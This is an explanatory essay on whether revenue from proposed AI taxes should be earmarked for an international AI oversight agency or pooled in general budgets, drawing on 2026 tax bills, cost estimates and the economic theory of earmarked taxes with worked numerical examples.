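# Earmarking AI levy revenue for international oversight or pooling it in general budgets

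## Ways to pay for international AI oversight

International oversight of artificial intelligence means setting common safety standards for advanced AI systems, checking that developers keep to them, and bringing governments together when something goes wrong. An agency with those duties would need money for inspectors, engineers and a good deal of computing power. Legislators in the United States and Australia have proposed taxes on AI companies and data centres, which could provide that money. A government that taxes AI can reserve the revenue for the agency by law, or it can put the revenue into its general budget and pay the agency a membership fee.

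Earmarking, or hypothecation, legally reserves the revenue of a particular tax for a particular purpose. Pooling puts the revenue into a general budget, from which all spending competes for money. Suppose a tax on data centres, earmarked for an oversight agency, raises $80 million in one year and $50 million in the next. Under strong earmarking, the agency gets $80 million and then $50 million, because the tax revenue alone determines how much the government spends on the purpose. Under weak earmarking, the law names the purpose, but the legislature can add other money or take some away. This can lead to crowding out, where a finance ministry responds to the $80 million by cutting the agency's general funding by the same amount, leaving its total budget unchanged.

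A compute levy is a tax on the computing power used to train or run AI, or on a proxy such as chips or data-centre capacity. A government could instead tax the revenue of frontier companies, which develop the most capable models. If the law sets the rate, the tax is a fixed-rate levy, and its yield rises and falls with the activity taxed. Under a cost-recovery assessment, the agency's governing body approves a budget, and the agency divides that sum among the firms that must pay. If the industry doubles in size, a fixed-rate levy brings in twice as much, while a cost-recovery assessment brings in the same sum by taking half as large a share of each firm's business.

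States also pay international organisations without any special tax. Member states owe assessed contributions under an agreed scale. Voluntary contributions are optional payments from states or other donors, and some organisations depend on them heavily. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) puts them at more than 75 percent of the World Health Organization's annual budget.

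People who work with international organisations also use "earmarking" for the conditions that donors attach to these gifts. A government may give money only for vaccines, or only for vaccines from its own factories, or on condition that none of it reaches a country it has sanctioned. Curl treats such restrictions as a problem to manage, since staff lose time to fundraising and reporting, and donors can bypass the organisation's formal decision-making. These conditions restrict the agency that receives the gift, whereas a tax earmark restricts the government that collects the tax. The choice between reserving AI revenue and pooling it concerns only tax earmarks.

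### Four arrangements

Firms or states could fund an oversight agency, with or without a dedicated tax. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rate | Who collects | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct levy: firms pay the agency | The treaty, or the agency's governing body | The agency | Firms that refuse to pay; a home state that repeals the duty to pay or leaves the treaty |
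| Passed-on levy: states collect the tax and hand it over | The treaty, or each legislature above an agreed minimum | National tax authorities | Each state's treasury or legislature, for the money raised there |
| Pooled levy: states keep the tax and pay assessed contributions | Each legislature for the tax; member states jointly for the contributions | National tax authorities for the tax; the agency for the contributions | Each legislature, by voting less than the state owes |
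| Compute-scaled contributions: each state pays by its share of compute | Member states jointly, through the budget and the formula | The agency, from states | Each legislature, by voting less than the state owes or disputing the count |

Even the direct levy, which looks the most independent of governments, depends on them, because an international agency cannot itself force a company in California to pay. Curl suggests that an AI agency could charge for audits, but even this modest fee would depend on member states passing laws that oblige the leading companies to undergo them. A company's home state could therefore block the charge, and only a few states are home to these companies. Relying on money from a few dozen companies also brings a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

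A levy that national governments collect and pass on can use existing tax systems. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that tax authorities already hold records for many AI firms and can check new filings against them, and that the firms already know how to file and pay. The weakness is that the money first goes into a national account, and a government that is short of cash or angry about the last inspection can keep it there.

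Pooling removes the legal link between the tax and the agency. What a member state owes the agency does not depend on whether the state taxes AI or on whether AI spending rises or falls. The agency instead depends on legislatures voting to pay, and member states do not always pay in full or on time. Its main response is to withhold something that members want. For an AI agency, Curl suggests scientific reports, model evaluations, emergency assistance or access to computing power.

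Compute-scaled contributions apply the principle of a compute levy to states instead of companies. The International Maritime Organization sets its members' contributions by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. Curl recommends both as models because members that get more out of the organisation pay more into it. On a compute scale, a state with 40 percent of the members' data-centre capacity would pay 40 percent of the budget, subject to any cap the members had agreed, and could raise the money however it liked.

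Faivre and Cen describe how hard it is to separate AI work from everything else a data centre does, and a state that pays according to how much AI work it reports has a reason to underreport. Members would also have to decide whether chips that an American company runs in Norway count towards the American or the Norwegian share.

Only the direct levy and the passed-on levy involve earmarking in the tax sense. Compute-scaled contributions tie a state's bill to AI activity, which may seem fair to the other members, but the legislature can refuse to pay as freely as it can under pooling.

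### How much money oversight would need

Proposals for an international AI organisation range from a small panel of scientists to shared laboratories, and some have called for total budgets above $100 billion. Curl grouped 20 existing international organisations by function, compared their budgets, and estimated what an AI body with each function would cost per year.

| Function | Estimated yearly cost | Points of comparison |
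|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) runs on about $10 million, with volunteer experts |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | Britain's AI Safety Institute had a budget of £100 million, its American counterpart $10 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model |
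| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Some of the money would go to existing bodies with expertise in a sector, such as the World Health Organization |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | The International Space Station costs its members $3 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | Global health funds spend billions on medical supplies; access to AI models could cost less |

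Each range spans roughly a factor of ten, so it gives little more than an order of magnitude. Budgets for nuclear inspections and climate reports show what governments agreed to pay, which may be well below what the work required. Several differences push the cost of AI oversight higher. The IPCC publishes every five to seven years, while reports on AI would need far more frequent revision, and Curl doubts that volunteers could keep up. Testing models takes computing power, on which one research laboratory, the Allen Institute for AI, was spending $30 million a year. The estimates also date from October 2024, and the industry has grown a great deal since. Curl calls existing budgets "imperfect proxies" and thinks political will is probably a bigger obstacle than money to enforcing standards.

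Still, oversight would cost much less than the taxes now under discussion would raise. Representative Andrea Salinas, a Democrat from Oregon, has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that large American data centres use. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. An enforcement agency at the top of Curl's range, $500 million a year, would take 28 percent of that, and one at the bottom less than 3 percent. A 3 percent tax on AI companies' revenue would raise the same $500 million from sales of about $17 billion.

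An international oversight agency could not sensibly spend all the revenue from a large AI tax. An earmark for oversight would have to cover only part of that revenue or apply to a separate levy with a very low rate. Strong earmarking of all the revenue makes sense only if the agency also runs laboratories or distributes benefits.

Audit fees look too small to fund the agency. Curl estimates that they would raise about $10 million a year, or between 2 and 20 percent of the cost of enforcing standards. He assumes that about 45 companies have the resources to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose systems) and that each would pay about $200,000 per audit, which comes to $9 million before rounding. He bases the price on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimate that AI audits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a thorough inspection of a frontier model might cost much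 more. Public companies in the United States spend an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial-reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If 45 AI developers each paid that much, the agency would receive $99 million, which is within the estimated range of enforcement costs. Whether fees could fund the agency therefore depends almost entirely on the price of an inspection that no international body yet carries out.

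### Where the AI taxes of 2026 would send their revenue

The existing tax proposals have other purposes. On 6 August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. AI companies would pay a tax based on either the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of data that a model processes) or their revenue from AI services, whichever amount is higher. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates would start at 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and would rise with unemployment.

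The money would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants for jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the rising rate would let the programme grow as the need for jobs grows. This is unusual for an earmarked tax, since most raise whatever the tax base yields, regardless of how much money is needed.

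According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA, all of the bill's tax receipts would go into a trust fund. The summary also lists $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study how AI affects work. This is the closest the bill comes to funding AI monitoring, though the bureau would monitor the labour market rather than AI systems.

Other American proposals follow the same pattern:

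- Senator Mark Kelly's bill of September 2026 would create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly.
- Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares, for a sovereign wealth fund. The proceeds would go to Americans directly or wherever Congress decides.
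- Senator Ron Wyden would tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators. His paper asked for suggestions on how to use the money, with help for people whom AI has harmed economically as a priority.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres consume, and to invest the proceeds in workers.
- Salinas's electricity tax could pay for public lands, affordable housing, the cleaning of hazardous waste sites and infrastructure.

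In October 2026, Australian Senator David Pocock called for a 5 percent levy on AI data centres. The Point, a news site of the Australia Institute, reported his estimate that it would raise $500 million, about what the country spends each year on new social and affordable housing through its main housing fund. Pocock compares the data centres to natural gas, from which he thinks Australians have not got a fair return. His suggested uses for gas revenue include debt repayment, aged care, housing and conservation.

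None of the sponsors of the six American proposals, including Casar, describes the purpose as AI oversight, let alone international oversight. Pocock's comparison is to housing. New York's charge on frontier developers, which pays for state supervision, is a rare exception.

The wider literature on options has a similar emphasis. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists ten taxes on data centres, ten on AI companies and their products, and fourteen on chips, data, automation and wealth or income in general. The aims in its executive summary are to raise revenue, make companies pay their share, make data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check power. They do not include paying for regulators. All 34 options are for local, state or federal governments, so none is a levy that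 belongs to an international body.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published its own survey, *Taxing artificial intelligence*, by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, in October 2026. In an August post that Leddy summarises, Patel and Tracy Gordon had warned that a specific tax on AI would slow adoption and might still raise too little to matter for the national debt. They preferred a broad reform of how the country taxes capital. Their concern about revenue doesn't apply to a levy for oversight, which has to raise only a few hundred million dollars, but the levy would still be a specific tax on AI.

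One likely reason oversight is absent is that displaced workers and people with high electricity bills vote, while an inspectorate abroad has no voters behind it. If so, an oversight earmark would have to compete with jobs and housing for the same revenue, though it would help that the sum is small.

### The case for funding oversight by tax

In a July 2026 paper, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University make the argument that is missing from the bills. They give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity by pricing it, to redistribute costs and gains, and to pay for the capacity to regulate.

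Faivre and Cen argue that the laws already passed by states such as California and Colorado work only if somebody monitors compliance, investigates violations and keeps up with new models. Governments struggle to compete with companies for people who can do this. Congress pays for such work through annual appropriations. For fiscal year 2026 it gave at least $55 million to AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which up to $10 million could go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal centre for AI evaluation and standards. NIST asked for $73 million for 2027. Faivre and Cen take these figures as evidence that oversight needs money and that annual appropriations are a limited way to provide it, since they depend on political priorities that may shift. A tax on the sector would bring in money every year from the firms whose activities make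 the oversight necessary. They cite as a precedent the user fees on tobacco companies that help pay for tobacco regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, but note that such a fee is legally different from a general tax.

Faivre and Cen describe the result as a "steady source of revenue". Their argument partly supports this. An earmarked tax would spare a regulator some of the yearly contest over appropriations, which is a real gain if that contest is what makes its income unreliable. But the receipts may not be steady, because they would vary with AI sales or data-centre use, and Faivre and Cen warn that firms may shift computing to places with lower taxes. A tax meant to discourage an activity also raises less money as it succeeds, so achieving the first of their three purposes may undermine the last.

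Unless a statute reserves AI levy revenue for international oversight, the money may not go where the levy's advocates intended. But reserving it makes it harder to redirect when needs change, and the main worry about AI may be chatbots one year and automated hacking the next. A government that has reserved its levy for testing language models would need a new law to spend the money on something more urgent.

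They also see a political advantage in the fact that Congress can pass tax legislation with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a supermajority to overcome a Senate filibuster. But a later Congress could repeal the tax by the same procedure. The argument also concerns a national regulator, whose money never has to leave the country that raised it.

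### The international bodies that exist so far

International institutions for AI are new, and the most ambitious one has only been proposed. In July 2026 the United Nations held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The European Union's statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called it the first time all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss AI governance.

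Ten days later, on 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its seat in Shanghai. China proposed the organisation, and the founding members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and several African and Asian countries (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). China describes its aim as international cooperation and global governance in AI, which is broader and vaguer than inspection. WAICO, the one new organisation with its own treaty, uses the familiar method of requiring annual contributions from its members. A member can leave with a year's notice but must still settle what it owes, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law.

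On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for something closer to an inspectorate. They asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, and for UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

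The absence of some countries affects an agency's funding as well as its authority. Member states can levy a tax on frontier companies or compute only where their laws apply. Without the United States and China, the signatories could still tax data centres on their own soil and AI services sold to their own citizens, but they could not reach most of the training of frontier models. Assessed contributions require only that members have budgets, so a coalition that starts without the main AI powers could pay for an agency out of general revenue long before it could rely on a tax on the firms the agency is meant to oversee.

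No international AI agency has yet been funded by an earmarked tax, so anyone choosing between earmarking and pooling has to draw on experience elsewhere. The choice depends on whether earmarking would give the agency a steadier income than contributions from member states, whether it would make voters, firms and legislators more willing to accept the levy, and whether it would entrench oversight by making it difficult or slow for a later government to undo.

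## Theory: does a dedicated tax fund the right amount, and steadily?

The best-known economic argument for earmarking is that it lets voters choose how much to spend on each public service. The American economist James Buchanan made it in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963). He analyzed the choice from the position of a single voter, who has to respond to whatever combination of taxes and services the political system offers. Traditional public finance theorists had modeled the government as a single well-informed planner, who could only lose by tying money to a purpose in advance.

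### One voter, two services

Suppose a government provides AI oversight and roads, and each dollar's worth of either costs a voter one dollar in tax. Under earmarking, each service has its own tax, and she chooses the two amounts separately. She supports more oversight until the last dollar she pays for it brings her exactly one dollar of benefit, and she does the same for roads.

*Earmarked Taxation* (Bös, 1999) summarizes pooling as a two-step decision in which a budget authority first fixes each service's share, and the voter then decides only how large the whole budget should be. The voter is like a shopper who can buy two goods only as a bundle. She buys until the last bundle is worth its price, even if one good in it is worth less to her than it costs and the other is worth more.

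An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on spending. The first dollar spent on oversight is worth $1.50 to the voter, and each further dollar is worth 2.5 cents less than the one before. For roads, the value starts at $3 and falls at the same rate. With separate taxes, she wants $20 of oversight and $80 of roads, because at those amounts the last dollar spent on each is worth $1. With one tax, her choice depends on how the revenue is split between them.

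| Tax arrangement | Oversight | Roads | Total tax she supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate taxes | $20 | $80 | $100 |
| One tax, 10 percent to oversight | $9 | $81 | $90 |
| One tax, 20 percent to oversight | $20 | $80 | $100 |
| One tax, 40 percent to oversight | $43 | $65 | $108 |
| One tax, 90 percent to oversight | $29 | $3 | $32 |

Switching to earmarking raises spending on oversight from $9 to $20 if the budget authority would otherwise give it 10 percent, but lowers spending from $43 to $20 if the authority would give it 40 percent. The switch changes nothing if the authority would choose 20 percent, the share the voter prefers. In the last row, a 90 percent share leaves so little for roads that the voter cuts the whole budget, and oversight gets less than it does with a 40 percent share.

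The effect on total spending depends on how sensitive her demand for each service is to price. In the example, a 1 percent rise in the tax price would cut the amount of oversight she wants by 2 percent and the amount of roads by only 0.5 percent. Moderately raising oversight's share of the budget therefore makes her support a bigger budget, while raising the share for roads makes her support a smaller one. Buchanan inferred that lobbies for price-sensitive services gain the most from pooling, because it gives them access to money that voters will pay for other services they badly want. He tentatively concluded that pooling somewhat increases total public spending.

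That conclusion appeals to people who want a smaller state, but *Tax Earmarking* (Carling 2007), a study for an Australian free-market think tank, notes that people who want a larger state also favour earmarking, because they expect voters to pay more for a named service they like than for government in general. The model doesn't settle the dispute, since the answer depends on what the budget authority would do with pooled money.

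For AI oversight, the case with the 10 percent share looks the most realistic. Legislatures dividing a general budget would probably give a foreign inspectorate that few voters support less than informed voters would want. But in the model, the right amount is whatever the voter wants. If she places little value on oversight, because the accidents it prevents are rare or because she has never heard of them, a separate tax will give it little money.

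Buchanan's conclusion also requires a fiscal system in which nearly every service has its own revenue, as Carling notes. No AI levy could meet that condition on its own. If the rest of the budget is pooled, one small levy leaves the voter with almost the same bundle as before, and the finance ministry can still adjust the rest of the oversight budget.

### Many voters and several officials

Later economists, notably Charles Goetz in 1968 and Edgar Browning in 1975, extended the analysis to group decisions. A majority may not choose as a single voter would. For example, three voters might have the following ideal budgets.

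| | Oversight | Roads | Total | Oversight's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | $10 | $90 | $100 | 10 percent |
| Second voter | $20 | $60 | $80 | 25 percent |
| Third voter | $60 | $70 | $130 | 46 percent |

If they vote on each service separately, the middle position wins both times, and they get $20 of oversight and $70 of roads. If they instead vote once on the total and once on the split, the middle positions are $100 and 25 percent, and they get $25 of oversight and $75 of roads. Pooling increases both services here, even though the voters, not a budget authority, set the shares. This happens because a different voter holds the middle position on each question. McCleary (1991) notes an exception in *The Earmarking of Government Revenue*, a review for the World Bank. Earmarking and pooling produce the same result if all voters want the same things, or if the same voters hold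 the middle position on both the size of the budget and its use.

Majority voting also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If the third voter wanted $600 of oversight instead of $60, the separate vote would still produce $20. In the standard theory of public goods, which McCleary traces from Adam Smith to Paul Samuelson, a government should expand a service as long as everyone's combined benefit from the expansion exceeds its cost. A vote on a dedicated tax produces the amount the middle voter prefers, which may be far from the amount this theory recommends.

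In McCleary's account, Goetz added support for a more modest claim that Buchanan had also made. Voters may refuse a tax rise because they don't know how the government will spend the money, and refuse new spending because they don't know who will pay. A law that combines the two can win their support and raise money that neither proposal would have raised alone. This is probably the most useful part of the theory for AI oversight, which few governments yet fund on any scale. It explains how earmarking could get a levy passed, but it doesn't imply that the levy would raise the right amount.

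Bös objects to the 1963 model's assumption that one voter decides everything once the taxes are separate. In practice, somebody has to organise the vote, somebody collects the money, and somebody else spends it. He models a parliament that supervises a taxing minister and a spending minister. The taxing minister knows better than parliament how willing people are to pay the tax, and the spending minister knows better what the service costs. Parliament has to give both ministers costly incentives to report this truthfully. Under these conditions, earmarking is the best policy less often than in older models with a fully informed planner. A parliament that wants votes chooses earmarking more readily than one that wants to maximise welfare, and the result is inefficiently high costs.

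An AI agency would have the same problem, but more severely. Its engineers would know what a thorough test of a frontier model costs, and few legislators could check their figures. Guaranteed revenue would give legislators one fewer occasion to ask about those costs.

### Revenue and need

The usual objection to earmarking is simpler than any of these models. In the foreword to *Hypothecated Health Taxes* by Jones and Duncan (1995), the economist Maurice Peston distinguishes two statements a government might make. It may say that a given increase in spending on nursery schools requires a certain increase in income tax, or that it has set aside a certain slice of income tax, which determines what it can spend on nursery schools. The second statement describes earmarking, and Peston finds it hard to see why the yield of a tax should determine how much of a service is desirable.

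McCleary's example is a liquor tax that pays for education. The amount people drink gives no useful information about how many teachers a country needs. An AI levy is more closely connected to its purpose, because a larger industry will usually have more models to test and more firms to inspect, but the connection is still loose. A price war could halve the industry's revenue while doubling the use of its products. A levy on computing power would bring in less if developers learned to train equally capable models on fewer chips, although the models would be no safer. A small laboratory with a dangerous system could also need more oversight than a large company selling customer-service software.

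The agency might even have more work when a fixed-rate levy brings in less. Firms that run short of money may cut their own safety staff or release products before they have finished testing them.

Two European examples in Bös show what governments do when an earmarked tax raises more or less than its purpose requires. A German state charged water users to compensate farmers for income lost to environmental restrictions. The charge raised more than the compensation cost, and the state dropped the earmark. Swiss law instead puts any surplus from the fuel tax into a special account, which pays for transport in later years when spending exceeds revenue. This keeps the money for transport, but it relies on transport eventually needing it, and if the tax rate is too high, the account grows without limit.

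More often, a levy raises too little, and a government can then top it up from its general budget. Carling thinks this defeats the purpose. When he wrote in 2007, Australia's Medicare levy covered only about a quarter of the cost of the health scheme, so it misled taxpayers about the price, and government decisions about general revenue determined what the country spent. An AI levy that raised $125 million of the agency's $500 million budget would have the same defect, and voters might think that oversight cost only $125 million.

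Not everyone accepts that pooling does better. Teja (1988), in *The Case for Earmarked Taxes*, questions whether earmarking seriously damages budgeting. McCleary is generally sceptical of earmarking but thinks its critics overstate how flexible general budgets are. Debt service and social insurance come first, and existing programmes gain supporters who make them hard to cut. The comparison is therefore between a levy whose yield has little to do with need and a budget process that also responds to need slowly. A government can bring the levy's yield closer to need by reviewing the rate every few years, but each review reopens the political contest that the earmark was supposed to avoid.

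### Who benefits from AI oversight

Supporters of earmarking can reply that the right people are paying. Under the benefit principle, people pay taxes according to what they receive from public spending. Petrol taxes that fund roads are the standard case, since people who drive more pay more. If the payers and the users are the same people, their willingness to pay also gives some indication of how much of the service to provide.

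Carling sets strict conditions for this to work. The government must be able to identify the beneficiaries, measure the benefit, and find a tax that falls only on those people. The service must not be meant to redistribute income. The tax must also cover exactly the full cost, or it gives the wrong price.

AI oversight fails most of these tests. It mainly benefits people in every country who might be harmed by an unsafe model, including those who have never used one. Frontier companies also benefit. Common standards spare them from meeting dozens of different national rules, an inspection may reassure their customers, and a careful company gains if oversight stops a careless rival from causing an accident that discredits the industry. But these are side benefits, and nobody has a good way to measure them.

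The companies may pass the full levy on to their customers through higher prices. Those customers are also among the people oversight protects, so the groups that pay and benefit would overlap somewhat more. The match would still be poor, because a business that spends a million dollars a year on AI services does not get a thousand times as much protection from oversight as one that spends a thousand.

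An earmarked tax also differs from an ordinary price. Bös stresses that a driver who pays the petrol tax cannot choose how many miles of motorway to buy. Only the middle voter gets the quantity she would have bought. Glazer and Proost (2007) argue in *Earmarking* that tax revenue reveals demand only if people who pay less also receive less, which requires that non-payers can be excluded. International AI oversight does not meet this condition, because a company or country that refused to pay would still benefit from a safer world and from the public confidence that oversight creates.

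Free-riding is a serious problem for an international agency because countries can benefit from its work without paying for it. An agency might cost $500 million and be worth $100 million to each of ten countries. The total benefit would be twice the cost, but no country would pay for the agency alone. Each would gain $50 million if all ten shared the cost equally, and would gain more if the other nine paid for everything. Earmarking in nine countries would not make the tenth contribute, so a treaty is needed whether members earmark the levy or pay from their general budgets.

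In one respect the benefit principle favours pooling. Jones and Duncan apply it to Britain's National Health Service and conclude that a service which benefits nearly everyone should have as broad a tax base as possible. The same reasoning applies to protection from dangerous AI systems. If it benefits everybody, they should all help pay for it, and general taxation comes closer to that than a levy on a handful of firms.

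A better argument for charging the firms is that they create the risk. Polluters pay for the same reason, whether or not they benefit from clean air. This justifies a tax that roughly reflects the harm, but it doesn't justify spending the revenue on inspection. If AI companies impose risks worth $3 billion a year on other people, and a good inspectorate costs $500 million, a tax equal to the harm would raise six times what the inspectorate needs. More generally, McCleary points out that a government can tax beneficiaries without earmarking the revenue, and can earmark revenue for things that don't benefit the people who pay.

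Fees for individual inspections seem closer to a price, but a fee equal to the extra cost of one inspection wouldn't cover the agency's fixed costs. Suppose the agency spends $400 million a year on staff and computing power before it inspects anything, plus $1 million on each of 100 inspections. A $1 million fee would raise $100 million, a fifth of the budget. A $5 million fee would cover the whole budget, but it could discourage small developers from submitting models voluntarily. McCleary shows that where average costs fall as output grows, as they do here, efficient prices leave a permanent deficit. General revenue or a levy on the whole industry has to cover it.

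Glazer and Proost offer a separate defence of tying policies together, which doesn't rely on the payers benefiting. Voters often cannot judge whether an agency is competent at its main task, but they can judge its work on a more visible one. Suppose they think a new agency has a 60 percent chance of being competent, and that a competent agency always produces a programme worth +1 while an incompetent one always produces a programme worth −1. Approving the programme blind is worth 0.2 on average. Approving it only if the agency has first done a related, visible job well is worth 0.6, because voters avoid every bad programme. For AI, the visible job might be publishing clear reports on incidents. But Glazer and Proost acknowledge that their argument works even if the money from one policy does not pay for the other, so it supports giving the agency a second task more than it supports a dedicated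 tax.

### A $500 million budget in good years and bad

Even if governments start with the right amount, the levy will raise more or less as the industry's revenue changes. If an agency needs $500 million a year and the taxed base, such as the annual AI revenue of all the firms that must pay, is $200 billion, a rate of 0.25 percent raises exactly what the agency needs. The same rate would raise $750 million if the base grew to $300 billion, and only $300 million if it fell to $120 billion.

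| Taxed base | Yield at a fixed rate of 0.25 percent | Rate that raises $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $750 million | About 0.17 percent |
| $200 billion | $500 million | 0.25 percent |
| $120 billion | $300 million | About 0.42 percent |

Under a fixed-rate levy, the agency bears all the risk. It has $250 million too much in the good year and $200 million too little in the bad one. The surplus can also do harm. McCleary reports the criticism that earmarked spending often escapes the scrutiny given to other spending, and can go to low-priority projects or unnecessary overheads. An agency that hired inspectors with the extra $250 million would have to dismiss them in the slump, and might not be able to rehire them later.

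A cost-recovery assessment moves the risk to the firms. A company with $10 billion of AI revenue pays $25 million in the normal year. If the whole base falls to $120 billion but the company's own revenue holds up, its bill rises to about $42 million. If its revenue falls in line with everyone else's, to $6 billion, it still pays $25 million. The total is tiny compared with the industry's sales in all three cases, but the rate rises when business is worst, which is when companies will be most inclined to ask for relief.

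The agency's income also depends on how it calculates the bills. If it announces a rate in January and applies it to revenue earned during the year, an unexpected slump leaves the agency short, as it would under a fixed-rate levy. The agency can avoid this by dividing $500 million among firms in proportion to last year's revenue and billing each for a definite sum. However, a firm in sudden decline then pays based on sales it no longer has.

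Cost recovery deals with Peston's objection because the amount now starts from a budget, but it gives up much of what made earmarking distinctive. Carling observes that an earmarked tax constrains spending less if a government can easily adjust the rate to reach a spending target. McCleary holds that earmarked funding must be reasonably automatic, and that money that depends on frequent political decisions starts to resemble general funding. Whoever has to approve the $500 million can approve $300 million instead. Models of commitment address whether a law or treaty can bind that decision-maker.

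The firms would also have a reason to watch the agency's spending. Glazer and Proost describe a model by Dhillon and Perroni in which citizens monitor a public agency because lower costs mean lower taxes. Under cost recovery, a company that pays a fifth of the budget saves $200,000 for every million dollars the agency cuts. That may reduce waste, but the company saves just as much per dollar cut when the agency cancels a useful inspection.

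#### How large a reserve

A reserve fund can steady the funding from a fixed-rate levy without annual rate changes. One year at $120 billion would leave a $200 million shortfall for the fund to cover, or 40 percent of the annual budget. Three such years in a row would require $600 million, more than a full year's spending.

The order of the years matters as much as their average. If the boom comes first, the $250 million surplus covers one bad year and leaves $50 million. If the slump comes in the agency's first year, the fund is still empty. Member states could start the fund with a one-time payment, but that money would come from general revenue, which the system was designed to avoid.

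They could also set the rate a little too high. At 0.275 percent, the levy raises $550 million in a normal year, of which $50 million goes into the reserve. The higher rate also reduces the shortfall in a bad year from $200 million to $170 million, so the reserve reaches the necessary size in just under three and a half years. The members should then cap the reserve and lower the rate. Without a cap, the reserve would grow into a surplus like the one that ended the earmark on the German water charge.

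A reserve works only if the tax base recovers. If the base stays at $120 billion, the $200 million fund runs out after a year and the agency must again choose between a higher rate and a smaller budget. A levy can also shrink its own base, because firms may reduce or relocate the activity it taxes.

Jones and Duncan warn that narrow tax bases tend to be more volatile than broad ones, and AI revenue is a very narrow base. Assessed contributions avoid this problem in principle, because a state can pay them out of income tax, sales tax and borrowing. But the arrears owed to existing international organisations show that states don't always pay their contributions on time.

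### A few large payers

A levy on frontier companies would depend on a small number of payers, and any of them might go bankrupt, sue or refuse. Some elementary probability shows how much that matters. Let payer *i* owe a share s_i of the budget, and suppose that in any year each payer independently fails to pay anything with probability p. The variance of that payer's contribution is p(1 − p) × s_i². Because the failures are independent, the variances add up, and the variance of the agency's income as a share of its budget is

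p(1 − p) × (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²).

Large payers dominate the sum, since a payer twice as big counts four times as much. For five equal firms, each share is 0.2 and the sum of the squared shares is 0.2. Under the United Nations scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22 percent and China about 20 percent, and the sum over all 193 members is about 0.10. Those two countries account for more than four-fifths of it. By this measure, the UN is about as diversified as an organisation with ten members paying equal shares.

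The next table assumes a $500 million budget and a 10 percent chance that each payer defaults. Expected income is $450 million in every row. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how much income typically differs from that amount.

| Payers | Sum of squared shares | Standard deviation of income |
|---|---|---|
| 45 equal firms | 0.02 | $22 million |
| UN scale, 2025 to 2027 | 0.10 | $48 million |
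| Five equal firms | 0.20 | $67 million |
| Five firms paying 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent | 0.27 | $77 million |
| Two states that collect 80 and 20 percent | 0.68 | $124 million |

Relying on five firms is riskier than relying on the UN's members, though by less than one might expect from comparing 5 payers with 193. The chance of losing at least a fifth of the budget differs more. It is 41 percent with five equal firms, where one default is enough, and about 19 percent under the UN scale, where such a loss nearly always requires a default by the United States or China. A levy on all of the roughly 45 companies that Curl counts as able to build foundation models would be less risky than either if they paid equal amounts, but a levy on revenue would take most of its money from the largest few.

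The comparison also assumes, with little reason, that firms and states are equally likely to default. A company that ignores a tax bill faces penalties in a national court, while a state that withholds its contribution mostly faces complaints. Good enforcement can therefore make up for having few payers. If states default with a probability of 10 percent, five equal firms give the steadier income as long as each defaults with a probability below about 5 percent.

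Default probabilities also differ within each group. Suppose the largest state on the UN scale has a 30 percent chance of withholding its money and every other member has a 5 percent chance. The average loss is almost the same as before, but the standard deviation rises from $48 million to about $57 million, and the largest state accounts for about four-fifths of the variance. This pattern is plausible because the biggest contributor has the most influence to gain by threatening not to pay.

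Defaults are less likely to be independent among firms than among states. Firms sell similar products, buy chips from the same suppliers and raise money from the same investors, so a crash in the AI market would hit them all at once. They could also sue together to block the levy. If the correlation between any two defaults is 0.5, the standard deviation for five equal firms rises from $67 million to $116 million. If they always default together, it reaches $150 million, the same as with a single payer. States can also default together, for example in a world recession or when a dispute leads a whole bloc to withhold its money, but their budgets do not all depend on one industry.

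Under a passed-on levy, the number of treasuries matters more than the number of firms. If four of the five firms had their headquarters in one country and the fifth in another, the agency would rely on two governments, as in the last row of the table. The government with four firms could stop 80 percent of the agency's income with one decision.

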